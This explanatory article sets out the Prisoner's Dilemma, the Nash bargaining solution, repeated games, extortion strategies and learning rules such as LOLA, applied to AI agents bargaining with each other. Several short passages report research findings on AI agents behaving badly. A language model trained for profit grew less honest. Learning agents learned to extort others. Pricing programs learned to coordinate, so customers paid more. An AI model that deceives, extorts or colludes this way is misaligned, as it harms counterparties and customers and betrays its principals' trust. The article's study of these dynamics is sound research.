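# The Nash bargaining solution and the Prisoner's Dilemma when AI agents bargain with each other

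## What do the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Nash bargaining solution describe?

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Nash bargaining solution are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The Nash bargaining solution, which the American mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is a rule for dividing the gains between two players who agree to cooperate. Economists and political scientists have used both models for decades to study firms, unions and states. Researchers now also use them to study AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions or make offers, usually on behalf of a person or firm (the agent's principal).

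Two AI agents that bargain with each other can reach a good deal, cheat each other, or walk away with nothing. Both models are needed to explain which happens, because an agreement needs terms that both sides accept and a reason for both sides to keep it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the discovery of the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied military strategy. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does,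 but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

The same encyclopedia entry has a gentler story about caps. Rose has a red cap and Bill has a blue one, and each would prefer the other's color. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and would happily own both. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The payoffs below measure how much each player wants each result, with Rose's payoff first.

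| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rose defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 2 by handing over hers and 3 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his cap, she gets 0 by handing hers over and 1 by keeping it. Keeping the cap gets her one more unit in both cases. Game theorists call a move dominant when it beats the alternatives whatever the other player does, so defection, which here means keeping the cap, is dominant for Rose. She can work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing anything about Bill, even whether he is rational. Bill faces the same payoffs, so defection is dominant for him too. Both keep their caps and get 1, although a swap would have given them 2 each.

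Talking first would not by itself get Rose and Bill to cooperate. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator (here 3 − 2 = 1), and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector (here 1 − 0 = 1). In games with fear but no greed, a credible reassurance from the other side can be enough to bring about cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance addresses only the fear. Even if Rose is certain that Bill will hand over his cap, she still gets more by keeping hers.

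A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switches away from it drops from 1 to 0, while in every other cell of the table at least one player would gain by switching. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The swap is Pareto-optimal, and so are the two lopsided outcomes, since any change from (3, 0) hurts Rose, and the same reasoning applies to the other player at (0, 3). Both players prefer the swap's (2, 2) to mutual defection, so the game's only Nash equilibrium is also its only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

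All of this concerns a single meeting. Players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, which changes the calculation.

Pareto-optimality doesn't rule out unfair outcomes, though. Both the fair swap and (3, 0), where Rose gets both caps, are Pareto-optimal, so the players need another criterion to choose between them.

### The Nash bargaining solution

If the players can make agreements that somebody will enforce, they no longer have to wonder whether to cooperate, but they do have to settle the terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) describes a bargaining problem as a situation with several workable agreements that both parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. For example, a buyer and a seller have a bargaining problem when both want the sale to go through but want different prices.

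Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced bargaining situations to two elements. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of payoffs that the players get if they reach no agreement. Agreements may include lotteries. For example, two people who cannot divide a bicycle can toss a coin for it. Lotteries make any weighted average of two feasible points feasible too, so a graph of the feasible set has no dents or gaps. Nash also assumed that the two players know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. His model leaves out everything else about a negotiation, such as who speaks first or who has the better temper.

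Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, rather than trying to predict the haggling step by step. He proved that exactly one point in the feasible set meets them all. Textbooks usually list four conditions.

1. Pareto-optimality. The players do not settle on one agreement when another would make both of them better off.
2. Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both players gain the same amount.
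3. Scale invariance. It makes no difference in what units, or from what zero, anyone measures a player's payoffs.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the players would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they had passed over.

The point that meets all four is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and neither may fall below the disagreement payoff. Each bracket is one player's gain over having no deal, so the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains.

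A short proof shows why these four mild conditions lead to a product. Scale invariance lets us change the units so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can now have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to that point would also be feasible, and a short step along it would give a product above 1, but 1 is the largest feasible product. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one edge along the line where payoffs add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and Pareto-optimality would leave only (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) remains the solution.

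That last step depends heavily on independence, which some rival bargaining solutions give up. Nash defended it by imagining two people who already agree on which bargain is fair. They should not object to a rule that forbids some other bargains, as long as the fair one stays available.

Nash's worked example is an exchange of belongings between two people, Bill and Jack. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigned to these items, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product only 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, and the change in the product depends only on these proportions.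 For the same reason, the rule doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Doubling all of Bill's values would double every product, so the same agreement would still have the highest one.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that haggle over groceries, gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The seller can get $1.00 for it on the open market, and the buyer can buy the same rice there for $2.00. The least the seller will accept is therefore $1.00, and the most the buyer will pay is $2.00. These limits are called reservation prices. Any price between them is better for both than the market, and the $1.00 gap is the surplus, the total amount the two can gain by trading with each other.

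At a price of p dollars, the seller gains p − 1.00 and the buyer saves 2.00 − p. The product of these two amounts is 0.16 at $1.20, 0.24 at $1.40 and 0.25 at $1.50, and it falls at higher prices. So the solution is $1.50. When both players value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash bargaining solution is always the midpoint between their reservation prices.

If another shop offers the buyer the same rice for $1.60, the buyer's reservation price drops to $1.60 and the solution drops to $1.30. The old price of $1.50 would still leave both sides better off than no deal, but the buyer would save only 10 cents while the seller gained 50, for a product of 0.05. At $1.30 each gains 30 cents and the product is 0.09. The price falls by 20 cents even though the rice and the seller's alternatives are the same and the buyer may never buy from the other shop. In this model, bargaining power depends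 mostly on what a player can get elsewhere, so an agent with access to a cheaper supplier should get a better price even if it is no better at haggling.

The Nash bargaining solution does not always split money equally. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out how it divides a pie between two people, one who values a share in direct proportion to its size and one who values it by the square root of its size. The second person is risk-averse, and would rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it. If x is the first person's share, the product of their utilities is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x is two thirds, so the risk-averse person gets one third. The two have equally good outside options and bargain equally well. The split is unequal because each extra piece of pie adds less to the risk-averse person's satisfaction than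 the one before.

### Where the models meet

Rose and Bill's swap can now be analysed as a bargaining problem. If they fail to agree, each keeps a cap, so mutual defection, (1, 1), is the disagreement point. They may also agree on lotteries between the four outcomes. The situation is the same for both, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and Pareto-optimality requires the highest equal payoffs available. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore mutual cooperation, (2, 2).

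Rose and Bill can still disagree about which deal to make. Rose could propose a lottery with a 60% chance of a plain swap and a 40% chance that she gets both caps. Her expected payoff would be 2.4 and Bill's would be 1.2. Bill would still do better than with no deal, so he can only object that the proposal is unfair. The formula also favors the plain swap, which gives gains of 1 and 1 and a product of 1, while the lottery gives gains of 1.4 and 0.2 and a product of 0.28.

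The result also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, the players could toss a coin to decide who defects alone, and each would expect 2.5, more than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition that excludes such cases: the payoff for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of what the lone defector and the lone cooperator get. The cap game meets this condition because mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and the average is 1.5.

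In the same game, the Nash equilibrium is (1, 1) and the Nash bargaining solution is (2, 2). The two ideas share a name but rest on opposite assumptions about promises. For the bargaining solution, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) assumes that the players agree on a joint plan, "an agreement that should be assumed to be enforceable". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agreements are not enforceable, so the bargaining solution identifies the agreement Rose and Bill ought to make but gives neither of them a reason to keep it. Even if they agree that (2, 2) is the only fair result, each can get 3 instead of 2 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it.

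Nash wanted to know whether self-interested players could arrive at his solution without relying on axioms. In a 1950 RAND paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, he derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. This work led to the Nash demand game. In the version that Rong and Roy trace to his 1953 paper of the same title, the players first announce their disagreement points and then make their demands simultaneously. The simplest form skips the announcements, and each player just names a share of the surplus. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get only their disagreement payoffs.

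Take the original rice trade, with $1.00 of surplus to divide. If the buyer demands 50 cents, the seller's best demand is 50 cents. If the buyer demands 70 cents, the seller's best demand is 30. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $1.00 is a Nash equilibrium, including some very unequal ones. There is also an equilibrium in which both demand the whole dollar and get nothing, since neither can gain by asking for less while the other asks for everything. No demand is dominant here. Each player has to guess what the other will ask for, and the equal split that the Nash bargaining solution recommends is one equilibrium in a crowd. (Models in which the players take turns to make offers can narrow the field.)

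In the demand game, two players who each demand 60 cents of the dollar get nothing, even if both are honest and want a deal. They fail to reach an agreement, as do a buyer who won't pay more than $1.20 for the rice and a seller who won't accept less than $1.70. The Prisoner's Dilemma describes a different failure, cheating on an agreement, as when a buyer agrees to pay $1.50 for the rice, takes it and never pays.

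Fearon thought that other international relations scholars had confused two problems when they argued over whether arms control or trade was "really" a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination problem, since nearly every treaty involves both. States first bargain over which of many possible treaties to sign, and then each is tempted to break the one they signed. A treaty that will last a long time is worth a harder fight over its terms, so making a treaty last can also make it harder to agree on.

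The remedies differ too. A court that enforces contracts can deter a buyer from taking the goods and keeping the money, and a shared idea of a fair price can help two parties agree on what to sign, but neither solves the other problem. Because both failures can leave the players with their disagreement payoffs, payoffs alone may not show which one occurred. To tell them apart, one has to look at what the players offered, what they accepted, and what they did afterwards.

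### AI systems as players

None of the mathematics so far depends on Rose and Bill being human. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) says that game theory applies in principle to any kind of player, but that its developers mostly had humans in mind, which influenced the situations they studied.

The simplest kind of AI player is a program that follows a hand-written rule, such as "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move". Another kind is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The newest kind is a language model that receives the game as text. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the prompt specifies the model's role as buyer or seller, the item, the model's own reservation price, and what it knows about the other side's reservation price. The model replies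 with a message and an offer.

A reinforcement learner can find a dominant move by trial and error, without a theory of what its opponent is thinking. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this by fixing one player's move. If Bill always cooperates, a learner in Rose's place earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he always defects, she earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection has the higher reward in both cases, so she learns to defect. In the demand game, the best demand changes with the opponent's fixed demand, so what the learner ends up asking for depends on whom it practised against.

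Payoffs need more careful interpretation when the player is an AI than when it is a human. In ordinary game theory, payoffs represent what the player wants, all things considered, so a player who prefers to be nice has different payoffs. With an AI agent, they usually represent what the principal wants, or a score that an experimenter has written into a prompt, and the agent may or may not act on them. A language model that cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma may not be trying to maximise its points, so its cooperation does not refute the dominance argument.

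The disagreement point needs the same care because changing it can change the agreement, as the cheaper shop changed the price of rice. Garrido-Merchán notes that the designer of a learning system has to specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but usually leaves this implicit.

AI agents also differ from people in ways that matter for both models. One difference is that an AI agent can be copied. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that can see that their policies came from the same code base. In the extreme case, two copies of a program with no randomness must make the same move when given the same input, a certainty Rose could hardly ever have about Bill. The only possible results are then (2, 2) and (1, 1), because the other cells of the table require the two to make different moves.

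AI agents may also be able to read each other's code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare this to a company reading another company's bylaws. The dominance argument assumes that Bill's move stays fixed while Rose considers hers. But if Bill's program reads Rose's before it moves, her choice of program can change what Bill does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2004 result by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium between programs that read each other, even when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once.

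Finally, an AI agent's dispositions come from its training. Rose cannot decide to like red caps, but *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that humans might reprogram an AI agent's preferences. The results may not be what they hoped for. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and trained it further to maximise its own profit from bargaining. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the terms came to favour the seller instead of converging on the midpoint price, and the two agents' combined gains fell below those of the untrained models. In this set-up, the combined gains are the whole surplus if there is a deal at any price, and zero if there is none. The loss can therefore only have come from the agents failing to agree on trades that would have benefited both.

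## When is it rational for selfish agents to cooperate?

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to cooperate. That can change if Rose and Bill expect to meet again. Suppose each of them starts every morning with their own cap and faces the same choice, and that after every round there is a probability δ (delta) of another. Neither knows which round will be the last. Each remembers what the other did and wants the largest possible total. (Economists also use δ to measure patience. A player who values tomorrow's payoff at 90% of today's behaves as if δ were 0.9.)

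### Grim trigger

One simple strategy that can sustain cooperation in this game is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. If Rose and Bill both play it, each gets 2 in every round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If Rose defects in the first round instead, she gets 3 at once. Bill then defects for ever, her best reply is to do the same, and she gets 1 in every later round. Her expected total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

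2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If Rose defects, she gains one unit now and loses one in every later round, so she is no better off defecting if she expects at least one more round on average. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game with these payoffs and δ = 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 and defection 7.

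A threat works only if the other player believes it. This one is credible because once either player has defected, each expects the other to defect for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the same kind of threat works in any game where some outcome is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium, provided that δ is high enough. They also note that it is still an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round, whatever the other does. A selfish player therefore has a reason to cooperate only if she expects her cooperation to affect what the other player does later.

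### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat is milder because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the cap game, cooperation requires the same minimum δ under both strategies. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains 1 immediately, but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. That later loss is worth 2δ today, so defecting brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2.

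Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs, and each program played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

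Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournaments through long runs of mutual cooperation. It never outscored an opponent within a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod lists four properties that helped a program succeed: it did not defect first, it answered a defection, it forgave afterwards, and its behavior was clear enough for the other player to adapt to. He had expected that it would be best to retaliate slowly, but the programs that retaliated quickly did better. This kind of cooperation doesn't require trust or conversation. Axelrod's example is the western front in the First World War, where the same units faced each other for long periods. Soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return.

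The tournaments are weaker evidence for tit-for-tat itself. Knight and colleagues recovered the programs from Axelrod's second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and a more elaborate relative won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had another winner. The choice of opponents mattered too. When the researchers entered every available strategy, the best program from that tournament came only 16th, according to *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the project. Reinforcement learning had produced almost all of the top fifteen. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of conditions.

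Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and in the cap game their average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes a generous version that leaves about one defection in ten unpunished, which is enough to break the cycle eventually.

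### When both players know the last round

Suppose Rose and Bill know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with a total of 100, when cooperating throughout would have given them 200 each.

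Axelrod did not tell the entrants in his second tournament how long the matches would be. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation had flourished in Axelrod's simulations because they allowed only a limited set of strategies. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibrium of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, though sometimes only after a long time.

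Backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other is selfish and rational, and sure that the other is sure of it too. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that selfish players can rationally cooperate without that certainty. Suppose Bill thinks there is a 10% chance that Rose can only play tit-for-tat. In fact she is selfish and free to choose. If she defects unprovoked, Bill learns that she isn't limited to tit-for-tat, backward induction applies, and both get 1 per round from then on. If she imitates tit-for-tat, Bill stays unsure.

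His doubt is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With 50 rounds left, Bill can cooperate until Rose defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 50 units if she is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if she isn't. His expected gain is therefore at least 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1, whereas defecting in every round would gain him at most 2.

Kreps and colleagues derived a limit on how early the first defection can come, assuming that the players don't settle for an equilibrium when another would be better for both. With the cap game's payoffs and a doubt of size q, neither player defects while more than 3 + 8/q rounds remain. A 10% doubt confines defection to the last 83 rounds, and a 1% doubt to the last 803. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so a 10% doubt guarantees at least 917 rounds of mutual cooperation in a game of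 1,000 rounds. The true number is probably higher, since in one of the paper's examples the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds although a player should defect only in the last one.

Only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. If Bill is unsure only about Rose's payoffs within a single round, and both know that his own are selfish, they still defect in every round. But even if Bill knows that Rose is not a tit-for-tat player, she has a reason to keep acting like one as long as she isn't certain that he knows, and he has a reason to keep cooperating.

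Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible with even a slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Whether language models defect when they know they are in the last round is a separate empirical question.

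### From the dilemma to a bargaining problem

The threat of permanent defection can also enforce unequal deals. Suppose Rose and Bill swap caps in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth Bill hands over his cap while Rose keeps hers. Over time she averages 2.25 per round and he averages 1.5. Bill is most tempted to cheat in the round just before he has to give his cap away for nothing, but even then he does at least as well by keeping the deal if δ is at least about 0.77. This deal needs a longer expected future than the equal one.

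The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove several versions in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Suppose the players could together produce a pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone. If they are patient enough, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields that pair.

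In the cap game, each player can guarantee 1 by always defecting. Very patient players can therefore sustain any feasible pair of payoffs in which both get more than 1. The best of these pairs lie along a frontier that runs from near (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to near (2.5, 1). At either endpoint, one player would get no more than from mutual defection and would have no reason to cooperate.

Every point on the frontier is Pareto-optimal, and Rose and Bill rank the points in opposite orders. Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem, with (1, 1) as the disagreement point. In the single game, the Nash bargaining solution was (2, 2), but the players had no reason to keep that agreement. Repetition gives them a reason, and they enforce the agreement themselves, without a court, a contract or readable source code.

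But the folk theorem does not determine which agreement they should choose. The Nash bargaining solution is one way to choose, and here too it gives the plain swap. The deal that favors Rose is also an equilibrium, though, so if she expects Bill to accept it, she has no selfish reason to offer him a plain swap.

### Extortion

Rose may not even need Bill's agreement to get the larger share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy for Rose enforces

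(Rose's average − 1) = χ × (Bill's average − 1)

where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 2, Rose's gain over mutual defection is always twice Bill's. For the cap game, Press and Dyson's formulas then give her a strategy with two rules:

- If Bill handed over his cap in the last round, hand over yours with probability 4/5.
- If Bill kept his cap in the last round, keep yours.

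When one player hands over a cap, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 2. Each time Bill hands over his cap, he loses 1 and has a four-in-five chance of getting 2 in the next round, so he gains 0.6 on average. Rose receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, so she gains 1.2. Bill can decide how often this happens, but not how the gains are split. If the next round is likely enough (δ of at least 0.625), his best reply is to cooperate every time. Rose then averages 2.2 and Bill 1.6, which is another point on the frontier.

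Rose's 4/5 chance of cooperating in return determines how she and Bill split the gains. If she always cooperated in return, she would be playing tit-for-tat, and the two would gain equally. If she did so only slightly more than half the time, Bill would still profit a little from cooperating, and the payoffs would approach 2.5 for Rose and 1 for Bill.

The strategy works best on a player who adjusts towards whatever raises his own score. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortion factor of 5, using the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, and in every run he ended up cooperating fully. A player who realises that Rose might change her strategy can instead defect until she offers better terms. By refusing, Bill lowers his own score by 0.6 per round and Rose's by 1.2. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either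 accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But refusing achieves nothing if Rose has "gone to lunch", as they put it, and left her strategy fixed.

Shulman objected to reports that extortion had replaced tit-for-tat as the best strategy. When the two play each other, tit-for-tat copies each of the extortioner's defections, the extortioner never cooperates after a defection, and they end in mutual defection. He describes a tournament in which an extortion strategy with a factor of 2 came second to last on total points, although only one entry beat its opponents more often. Extortion also tends not to last in evolving populations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, and *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that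 related strategies that forgive defections do well.

So extortion is effective against a single opponent who adapts, but much less so in a population of many agents. Learning agents adapt, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes some that learned to extort others but moved towards cooperation when they faced each other.

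### Why symmetric games hide the choice of a split

Axelrod's tournaments and the Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval* both use symmetric payoffs. In such a game, mutual cooperation is the obvious deal because it is equal and simple and gives the highest total payoff. An agent that has only learned to cooperate with cooperators will reach the Nash bargaining solution there without any rule for dividing gains.

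Suppose Bill values Rose's cap at 4 instead of 2. Defection is still dominant for both players, and mutual defection still gives each of them 1, but a swap now gives Rose 2 and Bill 4. The Nash bargaining solution is still to swap every round, with gains over mutual defection of 1 and 3 and a product of 3. Rose might think it fairer for both to gain the same amount, which would happen if she kept both caps in two rounds out of five and they swapped in the other three. Each would then average 2.4 per round. Patient players could sustain either arrangement by threatening to defect forever. But if Rose follows the equal-gain arrangement while Bill expects a swap every round, he will mistake the first round in which she keeps both caps for a defection and punish it, and both may end up with 1 per round.

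## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning end up cooperating?

Cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria between patient players. The folk theorem doesn't predict which one two agents will reach if they start without a strategy and learn from their own rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that learn by standard methods usually end up defecting, but researchers have found several kinds of training that lead to cooperation. Pricing programs sometimes learn to cooperate with each other without such training, and their customers then pay higher prices.

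### Why naive learners defect

Naive learning is reinforcement learning in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Suppose Rose and Bill both learn this way. Rose hands over her cap with probability p, and Bill hands over his with probability q. A cap costs its giver 1 and is worth 2 to its receiver, so Rose's expected payoff from one round is

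1 − p + 2q

Rose can only change p, so she lowers it at every step, and Bill does the same with q. If p and q both start at 0.9, each agent gets 1.9 per round at first and 1 by the end. Each step slightly raises the payoff of the agent that takes it and lowers the other agent's payoff by twice as much.

Agents that remember the last round can learn to cooperate. Let r be how much more likely Bill is to hand over his cap if Rose handed over hers in the last round, so that r is 1 if he plays tit-for-tat and 0 if he ignores what she did. Cooperating lowers Rose's payoff by 1 now and raises her expected payoff in the next round by 2r, which is worth 2δr today. She learns to cooperate only if 2δr is greater than 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.96, r has to exceed 0.52. If a computer picks Bill's two probabilities at random, r is that high only about one time in nine. In the other cases Rose learns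 to defect whatever Bill does, so he has no reason to cooperate either.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran early experiments with Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each move in each situation. After every move it updates one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

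Here α sets how fast the learner replaces old experience with new. Every Q-learner in the study learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Q-learners had more trouble playing against each other, partly because each one's behavior kept changing as it learned, and partly because neither had a built-in policy of encouraging cooperation. The agents that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

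### Learning that anticipates the other learner

If cooperation depends on a partner who reciprocates, an agent could try to teach its partner to reciprocate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces LOLA, a method that does this. A naive learner looks for the policy change that would most increase its reward if the other agent stayed the same, while a LOLA learner looks for the change that would most increase its reward after the other agent's next learning step. That step depends on both agents' policies, so a LOLA learner can account for how its own behavior changes what the other agent learns, which is the basic idea of opponent shaping.

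Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policies, written as lists of numbers, and let V₁ and V₂ be their long-run payoffs. LOLA moves θ₁ in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the slope with respect to each agent's policy. The first term, ∇₁V₁, is naive learning. In the rest, η is the size of the other agent's learning step, ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

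This extra term is zero in a single round of the cap game, because Bill's payoff falls by the same amount for every increase in q, whatever Rose does. She can't influence what he learns, so a LOLA learner defects just like a naive one. In the repeated game, Bill learns to cooperate if 2δr is greater than 1, where r now measures how strongly Rose responds to him, so her behaviour does affect his learning. She gives up some caps by raising her r, but this also makes Bill's next step more cooperative, and each cap he hands over is worth 2 to her. The extra term therefore pushes her towards reciprocity.

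Each payoff in Foerster and colleagues' experiments was 3 lower than in the cap game. On the cap game's scale, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged 1.94. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, since they had not programmed it in.

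Foerster and colleagues also paired the two learning rules with each other. The table below gives the average payoffs on the cap game's scale, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent learns naively | Other agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns naively | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| Agent uses LOLA | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whichever of the two rules the other agent uses, so a selfish principal choosing between them would pick LOLA, which leads to cooperation. A more complex learner that expects its opponent to use LOLA got only 1.83 against a LOLA agent, so the added complexity brought no gain in this test.

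But a LOLA agent needs access to the other agent's policy or a good estimate of it. The researchers tested both in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its color. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents with full access took their own color about 80% of the time, while those that had to infer the other's policy did so only about 60% of the time.

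LOLA is also inconsistent, as *COLA* (2022) explains, because each agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Separately trained LOLA agents can fail to cooperate in asymmetric games, where they may learn different ideas of a fair deal.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Small language models have also drifted towards defection under naive learning. One might have expected them to resist, because they start from training on human writing rather than from random probabilities, and further training makes them helpful and polite. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied naive learning to small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1,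 and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and left out the name of the game, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about it. All the models started with average rewards above the level of mutual defection and drifted down towards it.

In the study's other two games, agents divide items. Split No-Comm has two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 apiece to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. They say at the same time how many of each item they want, and if the claims exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Unlike in the Nash demand game, excessive claims don't prevent a deal, but they are wasteful because agents take items that the other values more.

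Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each round has ten coins, and each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Neither agent can tell who has the winning hand without learning the other's hand, so each sends one message before claiming coins. The hands and claims become visible after the round, which exposes any lies.

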